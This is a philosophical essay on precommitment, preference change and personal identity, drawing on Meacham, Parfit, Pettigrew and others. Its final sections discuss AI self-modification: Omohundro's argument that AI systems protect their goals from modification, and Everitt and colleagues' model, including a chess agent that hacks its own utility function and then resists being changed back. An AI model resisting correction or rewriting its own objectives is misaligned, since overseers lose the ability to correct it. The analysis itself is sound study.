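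"Binding" could mean having an extra option, such as a button that fixes all of Eve's later choices, or having the willpower to follow through on any plan. Meacham shows that the Binding Principle needs the extra option. Willpower wouldn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because the theory would still require her to accept each piece of apple, and a plan to refuse would violate it.

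Meacham rejects the principle because giving Eve a button puts her in a different situation. Her doing well with a button doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster without one. Omniscience would be desirable too, but nobody thinks a theory of choice can ignore its bad results for agents who aren't omniscient. He accepts a weaker principle, that a rule isn't at fault for a loss that no rule could have avoided without binding. But some rules do avoid Eve's loss without binding, and Meacham constructs one, called cohesive decision theory.

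A cohesive agent does what it would have bound itself to do. It evaluates whole strategies, where a strategy CS assigns an act to every decision problem, and each problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, its current values and its options. The score of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : CS) is the probability that the agent initially gave to w if it follows CS, and iu(w) is the value that it initially gave to w. Eve can stop after a finite number of pieces under this rule without having made a plan in advance. The rule closely resembles UDT.

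Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current values instead of its initial ones. Which version is used hardly matters for Eve, whose values stay the same. It matters a great deal for the agent with two promises, which must give up 10 to keep the first today and 5 to keep the second tomorrow. That agent values keeping its word at 8, but will value it at only 4 if it breaks the first promise.

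If the cohesive agent acts on its initial values, it breaks the harder promise and keeps the easier one, for a total of 3, even though by tomorrow it would rather break both. If it acts on its current values, it also breaks the first promise, because breaking one and keeping the other still looks best today. But tomorrow it values its word at only 4 and breaks the second promise too, for a total of 0. Keeping both would have earned it 1. The agent makes the same mistake as Strotz's planner who ignores future change.

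The version with initial values therefore protects the commitment by requiring the later agent to serve values it no longer has. Meacham's formula shows which act that agent should perform under the rule, but it does not explain why an agent with new values would keep following the rule.

### Changing one's preferences to make a threat credible

In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) avoids asking anyone to act against their current values. His main example is nuclear deterrence. A country's leader wants to minimize harm to everyone. An enemy can tell whether the leader would really retaliate, and will attack if the leader would not. But once an attack has happened, retaliation would only add to the harm, and it couldn't deter future attacks because everyone would be about to die.

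Gauthier's original theory allowed the leader to retaliate even though he preferred not to, because retaliating expressed a disposition that was rational to adopt. MacIntosh thinks a rational act must serve the preferences an agent has at the time, so he proposes that the leader change his preferences. The leader wants to minimise harm and sees that harm is least likely if he would prefer to retaliate after an attack, so he comes to have that preference. If the enemy attacks anyway, he retaliates because he wants to.

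MacIntosh's numbers imply that an attack does 50 units of harm and retaliation another 50. If the new preference prevents an attack 99% of the time, the expected harm is 1% of 100, or 1 unit. Without the preference, the enemy attacks and does 50 units of harm. The leader's hatred of harm is therefore a strong reason to become someone who would choose to inflict it in the unlikely event of an attack.

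The leader has to want retaliation for its own sake. If he wanted it only as a means of deterrence, he would stop wanting it as soon as deterrence failed, and the enemy would know this. MacIntosh considers this coherent because one can have a practical reason to acquire a preference for something that is not itself practical.

He also wants the change to be as small as possible. The leader should come to want retaliation only against attackers whom his readiness to retaliate would have deterred, and go on hating harm in every other case. Someone facing Kavka's toxin should likewise continue to avoid nausea, except nausea he had to intend in order to earn a million dollars.

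Kavka had considered this solution and rejected it. Retaliation is not preferable by the leader's present standards, so he can't come to prefer it just by seeing that the preference would be useful. He would have to treat himself as a mechanism and arrange for someone or something to rewire him, and Kavka regarded the result as corruption. MacIntosh replies that the new preferences are objectionable only by the standard of the old ones, which gave the leader reason to make the change. He grants that some people may be unable to change their preferences so directly, and says they would be foolish to sign a contract for a house while counting on the toxin money.

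MacIntosh's argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares most about keeping its own character intact, because changing its preferences would defeat that aim.

If MacIntosh is right, self-modification can produce a commitment as well as undermine one. The later agent already wants to do what the earlier one needed, so nothing has to bind him. But the commitment lasts only as long as the new preference, which the agent may also revise. Suppose someone offers the toxin drinker $10,000 on the morning after midnight to restore his old preference for avoiding all nausea. If he wants the money more than he wants to drink, then by MacIntosh's reasoning he should accept, and he won't drink the toxin.

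### Discovering a commitment

MacIntosh's leader turns himself into someone who will retaliate, but some writers think precommitment never creates anything new. In a LessWrong discussion of a baron who wants a countess to pay him, one participant called the idea of precommitting by self-modification "bogus", because a program's source code already determines everything it will do, including any changes it will make to itself. On this view, precommitting means learning one of the outputs of one's own code.

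An opponent answered that a program can edit its own text, recompile it and run the new version. The old program is then no longer running, and the baron has become a different agent. The first participant replied that the countess should care about the new code only as a clue to the original, since the original determined what the baron would turn himself into. But the same participant conceded that brains have no sharp boundary between code and data, so whatever the baron learns changes his code in some sense.

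Spohn says something similar about Newcomb's problem. A person may first hear about the boxes when standing in front of them, which seems too late for any decision to have influenced the predictor. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

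The discovery view is hard to fault as a description of a deterministic program, because whatever the baron does was always going to happen. It is less helpful as advice, because Sartre's gambler may examine himself at the table and discover that he is about to gamble. What a traveller discovers about himself in the desert may also no longer be true when he reaches town.

A critic of functional decision theory objected in 2026 that theories of rational choice are not theories about which dispositions are good to have, or about how to program an AI. In one example, everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if she expects you to cut off your leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. It is good to be the sort of person who would do it, but thirty years later you are already awake, and the critic thinks cutting off your leg would plainly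 be irrational.

Defenders of FDT disagree, but whether an agent can commit itself depends on what the later agent thinks. You could easily change your mind about decision theory in thirty years. If you come to share the critic's view and act on it, you won't cut off your leg, and a predictor who foresees this will leave you asleep. MacIntosh's solution would satisfy the critic, since the agent acts on the preferences it has at the time, but you would have to want to lose the leg.

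### Gandhi and the pills

An agent can also revise its preferences in small steps, each of which it has reason to take, and end up with preferences that would horrify its former self. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would. He is then offered the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be a thorough pacifist, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

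Gandhi might first decide to take no more than five pills, because he is sure that at 95% of his original reluctance he will still live by his ideals. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95%, so he cares a little less about pacifism and wouldn't much mind dropping to 90%. If he is comfortable dropping another five points at every stage, he will keep taking pills until he turns violent.

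An example with invented numbers shows why each step looks acceptable. Suppose Gandhi values each million dollars at 1 and counts a drop of x points below his present level as a loss of x²/10. The original Gandhi then values x pills at x − x²/10. Five pills are worth 2.5 to him, the most he can get, and a sixth would reduce the total to 2.4.

After each pill, however, he measures the next change from his current values, so the next pill is always worth as much to him as the first, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The sixth pill, which the original Gandhi would have counted as a loss of 0.1, is a gain of 0.9 to the man who is offered it. By the original Gandhi's values, all hundred pills are worth 100 − 1,000 = −900.

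Gandhi follows the same rule throughout the story, taking a pill whenever the result is good by his current values. Following a fixed rule doesn't protect an agent if the values the rule depends on can drift.

Gandhi slides all the way down only if each successive Gandhi ignores what the next one will do, like the drinker who goes to the bar expecting to stay sober. Suppose instead that every Gandhi foresees his successors' choices and that the offers end at the first refusal. A Gandhi with 9 points left would go down to 0, for a gain of 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. A Gandhi with 10 points would gain nothing, so suppose he refuses. A Gandhi at 19 can then take a pill, knowing that the slide will stop at 10, but a Gandhi at 20 will refuse. This pattern repeats every ten points, so the original Gandhi, at 100, refuses the first pill.

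One reader of Alexander's post reached the same conclusion by treating the whole slope as a single decision, so that taking one pill means taking them all. This keeps Gandhi peaceful, but he forgoes the five million dollars he could have had in exchange for changes he was willing to accept.

To get the money and stop at 95%, Gandhi needs a limit. Alexander calls it a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

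He has to do this before he takes any pills. After one pill he would prefer to set the limit at 94%, and at 95% he would like to use the same trick to stop at 90%. Each later Gandhi wants a limit as sincerely as the first did, but would put it in a different place.

Alexander's everyday example is a computer game that he wants to stop playing by midnight. At midnight another ten minutes seems harmless, and at 12:10 it seems harmless again. He can stop himself by treating midnight as the only limit he is likely to respect, so that the alternative to going to bed now is playing all night. The player has an advantage over Gandhi because he knows he will be miserable at work in the morning. Bratman's argument from regret therefore applies to him, but not to Gandhi, who at 90% will look back on the sixth pill with satisfaction.

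The penalty must therefore be large enough to deter Gandhi once he sees nothing wrong with taking more pills. At 95%, he expects to gain $2.5 million from another five pills, so his possessions must be worth more than that to him. He still values them as much as before because the pills in the story affect only his reluctance to kill. If they also made him indifferent to property, his friend's threat would not deter him. An oath, similarly, restrains him only while he still respects oaths.

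The friend also needs to be protected from the change. A friend who took the pills alongside Gandhi would become more relaxed about the limit as quickly as he did, and one who obeyed his orders would return the possessions as soon as he asked. Parfit's Russian nobleman, who expects to lose his youthful ideals, relies on his wife much as Gandhi relies on the friend.

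## What counts as the same agent after its values change

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, so if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only his later self.

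The ideals do fade. The older man asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

The person who received a promise can usually cancel it, except when something clouds his judgment, as when a smoker who asked a friend to withhold cigarettes begs for one. But the older man is calm and has thought about what he wants. If he is the person his wife made the promise to, he can release her. Parfit concludes that she can consider herself still committed only if she thinks she made it, in some sense, to someone else.

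Whether the older man is the same agent as the younger one therefore affects the two commitments in the story in opposite ways. If he is the same agent, the pledge to give up the land is his own, but he can also release his wife from her commitment so that she can help him escape the pledge. If he is a different agent, he can't release her, but it is unclear why he should lose his estate because of someone else's pledge.

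### Same program, same values, same rule for changing

If we assume the source code is fixed, the two men are the same agent because one procedure produced both the pledge and the request to revoke it. If that procedure is UDT with an unchanging utility function, the older man will honour the pledge, since giving the land away is part of the policy he chose at the start. But another fixed program could pledge the land at 25 and ask for it back at 45, and the fact that the man had run the same program all along would give him no reason to keep his word.

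Sharing a program also isn't enough to share a commitment. Parfit (1984) imagines fifty living replicas of Greta Garbo as she was at 30, and says we could describe them as fifty tokens of one type. Suppose there were fifty replicas of the young nobleman, each heir to a different estate, and a lawyer asked only one of them to sign the document. The other forty-nine would have signed it too, but they haven't given away their land.

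The young man proposes a stricter criterion, under which he survives only as long as his ideals do. By this standard the older man is someone else, so the pledge isn't his and he can't release the wife. But people precommit largely because they expect to want something different later. The young man needs the document mainly in case his values change, and in that case the criterion leaves nobody for the pledge to bind. The criterion also depends on which values are essential, and the two men may disagree. The older man could say that socialism was a phase and that he has always cared most about his family.

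A more lenient criterion allows an agent's values to change as long as they change by a rule that the agent had all along. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) surveys how decision theorists model such changes and distinguishes between learning about the world and changing what one fundamentally wants. Suppose the older man has learned that peasants who received land elsewhere soon lost it to moneylenders, and he now thinks he can help his own peasants more by keeping the estate and lowering the rents. His probabilities have changed but his utility function hasn't. The young man presumably wanted to respond to evidence, so the rule that makes the older man the same agent also gives him a good reason to revoke the document.

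If the nobleman has simply come to care less about peasants, the change is fundamental. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's reason-based decision theory traces such changes to the reasons that motivate a person. The peasants' poverty no longer moves the nobleman, so his ranking of the options changes. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that this theory doesn't cover people who acquire a preference between options they had never ranked.

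Other models only require the new preferences to be consistent with each other. Say the young man would rather give the land to the peasants than leave it to his children, and would rather leave it to his children than spend it on himself. If he comes to prefer spending it on himself to giving it to the peasants, he has to give up at least one of his other two preferences to stay consistent. It doesn't matter for consistency which one he gives up or why he changed.

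None of these models determines which changes an agent should accept as its own. "Become whatever comfort makes of you" is also a rule, and the older man may have followed it perfectly, as Gandhi followed a single rule with every pill. The young man could exclude such rules by listing the kinds of change he approves of, such as learning and honest argument. But he would base the list on his present values, and the older man might write a different one.

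### Chains of psychological connection

Parfit bases his own criterion on direct psychological relations between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Two stages of a life are connected to the extent that such relations hold between them, so connectedness comes in degrees. They are continuous if a chain of such relations links them, even if no direct relation holds between them. A man who can't remember a day twenty years ago is still linked to it by continuity of memory if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before.

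He compares a person to a nation. It may be unclear whether the same nation survived in England after the Norman Conquest, but once we know how far its people and political system continued, there is nothing more to find out.

The older nobleman is continuous with the younger one, so the pledge would bind him if continuity were enough. Parfit holds that connectedness matters as well, because continuity can survive almost any loss. He imagines learning that, two days from now, he will remember only the experiences he has tomorrow. His continuity of memory would be unbroken, yet most people would be appalled at the prospect.

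How strongly the pledge binds the older man is then a matter of degree. Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. The young man can't avoid this by pledging on behalf of "I, and all my later selves", because one can plausibly reply that he can bind only his present self. A promise *to* someone's later selves doesn't have this problem, since anyone can promise to help a third party.

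Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the principle that one self can't bind another undermines Parfit's example. If the principle holds, the young man has no right to sign away land that will belong to his older self. He may give away only land that he inherits while he is still the same self, and then he would have no need to worry about revocation. Parfit applies the rule that only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, so the wife must refuse when her older husband asks to be released. But her refusal holds the older man to the younger man's pledge, which violates the first principle. Both rules follow from Parfit's view of persons, and Beck says Parfit would have to show a relevant difference between them to justify applying only one.

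A defender could compare the document to a will or a gift. A father who gives away his fortune leaves his son poorer without making any promise on the son's behalf. The comparison works only if the young man inherits the estate before he loses his ideals. Otherwise, he has given away something he never owned. Beck adds that the older man still has many of his earlier memories, traits and projects. The wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him, so perhaps her husband keeps some right to cancel it.

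Parfit says only that his view of personal identity makes some moral claims more plausible. It may even make sense to think that people inherit their parents' commitments, and in that case later selves could inherit commitments from earlier ones.

### Holding oneself to the pledge

The criteria so far compare the two men from the outside, whereas Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argues that an agent has to achieve unity. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, sets out her view in order to criticise it. According to Korsgaard, anyone who forms an intention identifies with a general principle and expects it to still guide them when they act. She thinks someone who willed each case separately, without a general principle, would be only a "heap" of unrelated impulses.

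On this view, the pledge binds the older man if he still accepts the principle behind it. He no longer believes that land should belong to those who work it. But if he also signed because he saw himself as someone who keeps his word, and he still sees himself that way, he has a reason to give up the land even though he now thinks the gift is foolish. An agent whose values have changed would need a reason of this kind to keep its precommitments.

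Hinchman objects that Korsgaard simply assumes only a shared principle could unify an agent over time. He thinks trust can do it. When you follow through on an intention without reconsidering it, you trust the earlier self who formed it. The older nobleman considers his younger self naive, so he lacks this trust.

Bratman's argument from expected regret gives the older nobleman no reason to honour his pledge, because he will be sorry to lose the land and content to keep it. Hinchman argues that even where expected regret favours following through, it isn't enough to make an intention possible. In his version of Kavka's toxin puzzle, you have an important lecture to prepare for, and reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would ruin your preparation. You would therefore regret reconsidering and wouldn't regret drinking. Hinchman thinks you still couldn't form the intention, because the absence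 of regret has nothing to do with your reason for intending to drink. Similarly, the nobleman might keep his pledge without regret only because raising the subject would start a quarrel with his wife. He would then be acting to avoid the quarrel, not because of the pledge.

A commitment of this kind lasts only while the agent keeps holding himself to something. If the older man no longer cares about land reform, keeping his word or his younger self's judgment, neither Korsgaard nor Bratman gives his wife an argument that would move him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, someone who changes so much that none of their large-scale concerns persist may be unable to avoid choosing inconsistently over time.

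### Why approval at each step is not enough

The young man might hope to avoid such a transformation by making sure he approves of each small change as it comes. Parfit's example of imaginary people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do, shows how little this guarantees. Eve, the first of them, divides into two people who begin with all her memories and intentions, and for her this is about as good as ordinary survival. The same is true at every later division. Yet by the fiftieth person in the line, Quinquagesima, nothing distinctive of Eve may be left. Quinquagesima can still swim, talk and remember some general facts, but she has none of Eve's own memories, ambitions or character.

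Suppose the nobleman's commitment to socialism starts at 100 and falls by 5 points a year for twenty years. Each year's man approves of any successor within 10 points of himself. The young man approves of the man he will be in one or two years, but not the man he will be in three, who will be at 85. Each man in the series approves of the next, but the last man, at 0, is what the young man signed the document to guard against.

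If an agent approves of any successor whose values are close enough to its own, each version may approve of the next while the first rejects the last, because small differences add up. Requiring identical values would prevent this, but it would also forbid any change of values. The young man could instead approve of a successor only if he also approved of everyone that successor would go on to accept. He would then have to reject even the man he will be next year, who would go on to accept someone the young man rejects. This requirement resembles the trust between agent-moments that some formal work examines.

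People care about how their later selves differ from them, as well as how much. Parfit says that he might welcome losing his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life, even though he would be much less connected to his later self. The nobleman might likewise approve of a distant successor who was braver and more generous, but reject a close one who had become slightly cruel. But each man in the series judges by his own standards, so the last can satisfy his immediate predecessor and horrify the first.

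### Whose values should decide?

The nobleman tried to protect a decision while his values changed for other reasons. People also make decisions that change their values, such as having a child or moving to another country. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls the experiences that follow "personally transformative" and argues that they create a problem for standard decision theory.

Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. But the theory doesn't specify which utility function to use when the act will replace the agent's current one. Weirich similarly argues in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* that maximising expected utility is not a sufficient rule when carrying out an option changes the chooser's beliefs and desires.

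The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* uses three cases to show that neither your present self nor your future self should always decide. In the first, you love Disney water parks and can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one, but you know you will have lost interest by then. You shouldn't pay, because only your future self would be there to enjoy the trip or not. In the second, you expect to become illiberal about immigration and can now choose the policy your country will have in twenty years. You should follow your present values, because you regard the later ones as mistaken. In the third, you must choose between a growing friendship and a dream job abroad that will open up in twenty years. You favour the job now but will later favour the friendship, and both opinions seem to count.

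To capture these judgments, the post divides the utility of an outcome o at time t into three parts:

U_t(o) = OU_t(o) + Σ ESU_i(o) + Σ MSU_i(o).

OU is the objective value the agent believes the outcome has, and only the agent's present opinion counts. ESU is the value of having certain things in one's life as a whole, such as a friendship. MSU is the value of experiences while they are happening. ESU and MSU are summed over every moment from now on, so later selves contribute to both.

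The nobleman's pledge is most like the immigration case, since he thinks justice requires him to give the land away. Under this rule he should follow his present opinion and sign the document. But if the older man now believes that justice favours inheritance, under the same rule he should revoke it. The rule doesn't determine whether the earlier decision should bind the later man.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a modern counterpart to the nobleman. Fernando's pension scheme offers him an irrevocable choice to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He would like to do this now, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children.

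Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves and combining their values as a weighted average. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he explains that the present self decides for the whole group until another self takes over. It must give some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, and to past selves if it owes them gratitude for their sacrifices. These duties allow a wide range of weights.

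Suppose that the nobleman, before he inherits, can go to teach in a poor village (option A) or take a post in a ministry (option B). By his present values, A scores 10 and B scores 6. But village life would wear him down until he longed for comfort, and by the values he would then have, A would score only 2. The ministry would turn him into a contented official who gave B a 7. If the present self has weight w and the future self has the rest, the totals are

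A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w.

A scores higher than B only if 9w is greater than 5, so the present self needs more than 5/9 of the weight. With equal weights, A scores 6 and B scores 6.5, so the idealist should take the desk job.

A past self could change the result. Say that as a boy he dreamed of living among the peasants, and by the boy's values A scores 9 and B scores 3. If the present and future selves share the remaining weight equally, A wins once the boy has more than 1/13 of the total, or just under 8%. On Pettigrew's account, whether the boy deserves that much weight depends on what he gave up. The same reasoning weakens the case for the pledge, because the older nobleman received his estate from his family and may owe little of it to any sacrifice by his younger self.

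The result also depends on the selves using the same scale, without which the threshold of 5/9 is meaningless. If the future self's scores were doubled, to 4 and 14, its order of preference would be the same, but A would then require w to be greater than 5/7. Pettigrew's book devotes a chapter to whether different selves' utilities can be compared at all.

An agent also can't avoid choosing how to weight its values at different times by asking which option it will be glad to have taken. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around age 40. If she waits three months to conceive, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably come to love the child she has and prefer that child to any she might have had instead. She would be sincerely glad, but that seems a poor reason for not waiting.

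The ministry might leave the nobleman glad in the same way. In both cases, the later self approves of the choice because the choice shaped the values that self uses to judge it.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that some changes in a person's values are that person's own doing. She begins with a paradox adapted from Galen Strawson. If my new values follow from my old ones, my old self already contained the new one, so I haven't created a new self, and if they don't follow, the change isn't my doing.

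Callard's answer is to give the later self authority over the present one. An aspirant is someone trying to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully have, such as a love of music. She looks up to the person she is trying to become and judges her present efforts by that person's standards, as far as she can understand them, rather than judging that person by her own. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they have one side that makes sense to her now and another that only the later self will fully see. The aspirant's present desires can explain why she practises, while the later self supplies the standard for whether she is getting it right, so the future doesn't have to cause the past.

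The nobleman may once have been an aspirant, if he began reading about the peasants before he cared much about them. But he dreads becoming a cynical landowner and isn't trying to become one, so on Callard's account the older man gains no authority over him just by coming later. The account thus distinguishes growth that a person works towards from the value drift that the nobleman fears.

It helps less with the case of a young man who admires hard-headed landowners and tries to become one. He too would be guided by the person he hoped to be. But if he had promised the land to the peasants before he started, they could reasonably ask why his new standard should release him from that promise.

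### Trades between successive selves

Some writers deny that the nobleman's younger and older selves need to agree. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, the idea that a person at different times is no more a unified decision-maker than two different people are. On this view, the older nobleman makes no mistake in reasoning when he acts on his own values. He may still have reasons to cooperate with his younger self, but they would be the same reasons separate agents have to cooperate.

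A LessWrong writer suggests how agents with different goals might cooperate across time. The example is a creature that pursues its goals sensibly each day, but whose goals change completely at midnight. On Monday it wants to create art, and on Tuesday it wants to spread happiness. Monday's agent can prepare materials for Tuesday's, but Tuesday's agent can't send anything back to Monday. Tuesday's agent might still help Wednesday's, because it believes that agents like itself tend to act alike and it wants Monday's agent to have helped it. Or it might repay Monday's agent by making some art, if Monday's agent had helped only because it predicted repayment.

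The nobleman could make a trade of this kind. Suppose the young man loses 2 by looking after his health and the older man will gain 6 from it. The older man will lose 4 by giving up a third of the land, and the young man gains 9 from that. Overall, the young man gains 7 and the older man gains 2. Each man's gain is measured by his own values, so the trade doesn't need the common scale that Pettigrew's weighting requires.

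But the older man already has his health when his turn comes, like Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, with his younger self as the driver. A commenter on the post pointed out that an ordinary EDT agent would have no reason to repay an earlier self once it knew how helpful that self had been. The writer agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for UDT agents, or for agents unsure whether they exist only in someone's prediction. Other agents need the deal to be enforced. The nobleman could write his document to cover only a third of the land and ask his wife to enforce that.

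Treating the selves as separate agents also makes some precommitments look worse. Another commenter compared locking in one's present values to brainwashing someone else into agreeing. A document that takes land from the older man is milder, because he can still want it back.

### When an agent can edit the test of sameness

The young nobleman gave his wife a test to apply: if he loses his ideals, he is no longer the man she married. Suppose he had applied the test himself instead, and at first thought a real socialist needs a score of at least 80. After losing 5 points a year for twelve years, he is at 40, but he has also lowered the pass mark to 30 as his idea of a real socialist softened. He examines himself honestly and concludes that he hasn't changed in any way that matters, even though he failed the original test years ago.

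Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, a paper from April 2026, studies this problem in AI systems that can modify themselves, including the tests by which they would be recognised as the same. Perrier represents three things that such a system does as linear operators on a space of possible states. U updates the system, D applies the tests that tell its features apart, and R produces its description of itself. The commutator

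[U, D] = UD − DU

is zero if the order of updating and testing makes no difference.

Perrier represents identity with a projector Π, an operator that picks out whatever part of the state counts as the system itself, such as its behaviour or causal history. An operation preserves that part if it commutes with Π. The system has *unconditional* identity if some nontrivial projector (one that doesn't pick out everything or nothing) commutes with all of U, D and R.

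If updates alter the tests D, then [U, D] isn't zero. Perrier proves that when the self-description R is built from D and from things that updates leave alone, [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. Unless those terms cancel or vanish, [U, R] isn't zero either, so a system that describes itself and then updates the description ends up with something different from one that updates first and then describes itself. Any projector that commutes with both U and D must also commute with [U, D], and most candidates won't.

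On this account, the system generally no longer has an internal standard that stays fixed through every update. Its identity becomes what Perrier calls "supplemental", meaning that it is the same system only relative to an outside frame that holds part of it fixed. For ordinary software, version-control records and the institutions that keep them provide this frame. If a self-editing system splits into several copies, it likewise needs an outside rule to decide which copy, if any, is the original.

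Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its proof supports. Perrier acknowledges that the algebra restricts unconditional identity without ruling it out, but concludes that no identity projector exists unconditionally under strong self-modification. Suppose, however, that a system has two parts that its operations never mix, and that updating and testing interfere with each other in one part but both leave the other alone. The projector onto the untouched part commutes with U, D and R, so the system keeps an unconditional identity even though it edits some of its tests. This doesn't settle whether the untouched part should count as the system.

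The result also covers only systems whose self-descriptions depend on the tests that updates can change. It doesn't cover agents that revise their plans while the underlying model stays frozen. The boundary isn't always clear even in the paper. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and checks the results against benchmarks, is given as an example of a system with a fixed standard but is also included in the class of systems without one.

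Perrier finds a stable basis for human identity in the living body. The nobleman's wife could use it to recognise her husband after twenty years, but not to decide whether the pledge still binds him, and Parfit considers bodies morally trivial. She has to supply the outside standard herself. Beck observes that twenty years would change her as well, perhaps so much that she is no longer bound by the promise to refuse.

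## Proofs about agents whose acts choose their successors

The young nobleman's values might fade whether or not he wanted them to. Mathematical work on self-modification usually starts instead with an agent that chooses what it will become and knows how each possible successor would behave.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that such an agent will normally keep its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also work towards it, so it has a reason to stop them from losing the goal. Omohundro expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification, though some exceptional systems would want to change theirs. The nobleman signed his document for much the same reason.

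The argument assumes that the agent foresees what its later versions will do and judges them by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and proved what can happen when either assumption fails.

### Acts with two parts

In the model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent then observes), and both become part of the history. A utility function u scores each step between 0 and 1 on the basis of the history so far. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps, so that the total is

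(u at step 1) + γ · (u at step 2) + γ² · (u at step 3) + …

An agent that scores 1 at every step gets the maximum total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Everitt and colleagues then make every act a pair (w, p). The world action w affects the environment, while p names the policy that will choose the next act. The name could be the text of a computer program, for example. An agent that wants to stay as it is names the policy it already has. A policy assigns an act to every history, and every act names a policy, so there are always more policies than names. The agent can't choose a policy that has no name.

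In another version of the model, p selects the next utility function, and the successor acts optimally by that function. The two versions are nearly equivalent, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that awards 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in either version, since a program that learns from its history can follow one fixed policy throughout.

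Everitt and colleagues also assume that p has no direct effect on percepts or utility, so the environment responds only to world actions and the agent gets no bonus or penalty for changing itself.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

An agent choosing between acts in this model must decide whether to score the future by its own utility function or its successor's, and whose policy it expects will guide action then. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by their answers to these two questions.

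A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and expects its future actions to follow its present policy, even if it has just selected a different one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects future actions to follow its successor's policy.

If h is the history after the next act and percept, the value of an act to each agent is the average, over possible percepts, of

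hedonistic: u_next(h) + γ · V(h, π_now)

ignorant: u_now(h) + γ · V(h, π_now)

realistic: u_now(h) + γ · V(h, π_next)

Here V(h, π) is the value of continuing from h with policy π, which each agent calculates by its own rule. The hedonistic agent's formula also contains its present policy, but Everitt and colleagues note that replacing that policy with the successor's would not change their result about this agent.

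An invented example shows how much the three agents can differ. Let γ be 0.9. An agent can take act A, which earns 0.8 at every step from now on and leaves the agent unchanged. Or it can take act B, which is available only now, earns 0.9 once, and turns the agent into a successor that scores every outcome 1. This successor has no reason to prefer any act, and it achieves nothing by the original agent's standard.

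The realistic agent values A at 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. It values B at only 0.9, because it knows that nothing of value will follow, so it chooses A. The ignorant agent also values A at 8, but it expects to go back to earning 0.8 a step after B, so it values B at 0.9 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.1. It chooses B and gets 0.9. The hedonistic agent evaluates B with the new utility function from the start, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so it also chooses B.

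| Agent | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Earned by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 8 | 0.9 | A | 8 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8.1 | B | 0.9 |
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | B | 0.9 |

The ignorant agent makes the same mistake as the promise-breaker who treated its honesty as fixed and lost a ride through the desert. The hedonistic agent predicts correctly what will happen but judges its options by what it will later be glad of, as the nobleman would if he took the desk job. In Pettigrew's terms, a hedonistic agent gives all the weight to its later selves, and a realistic agent gives it all to its present self.

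### What Everitt and colleagues prove

Theorem 14 states that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to immediately adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to every history. Each step then contributes 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum possible because no step can score more than 1.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for making legal moves and winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its own utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic agent enters the command and loses interest in chess. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving and preventing anyone from changing it back.

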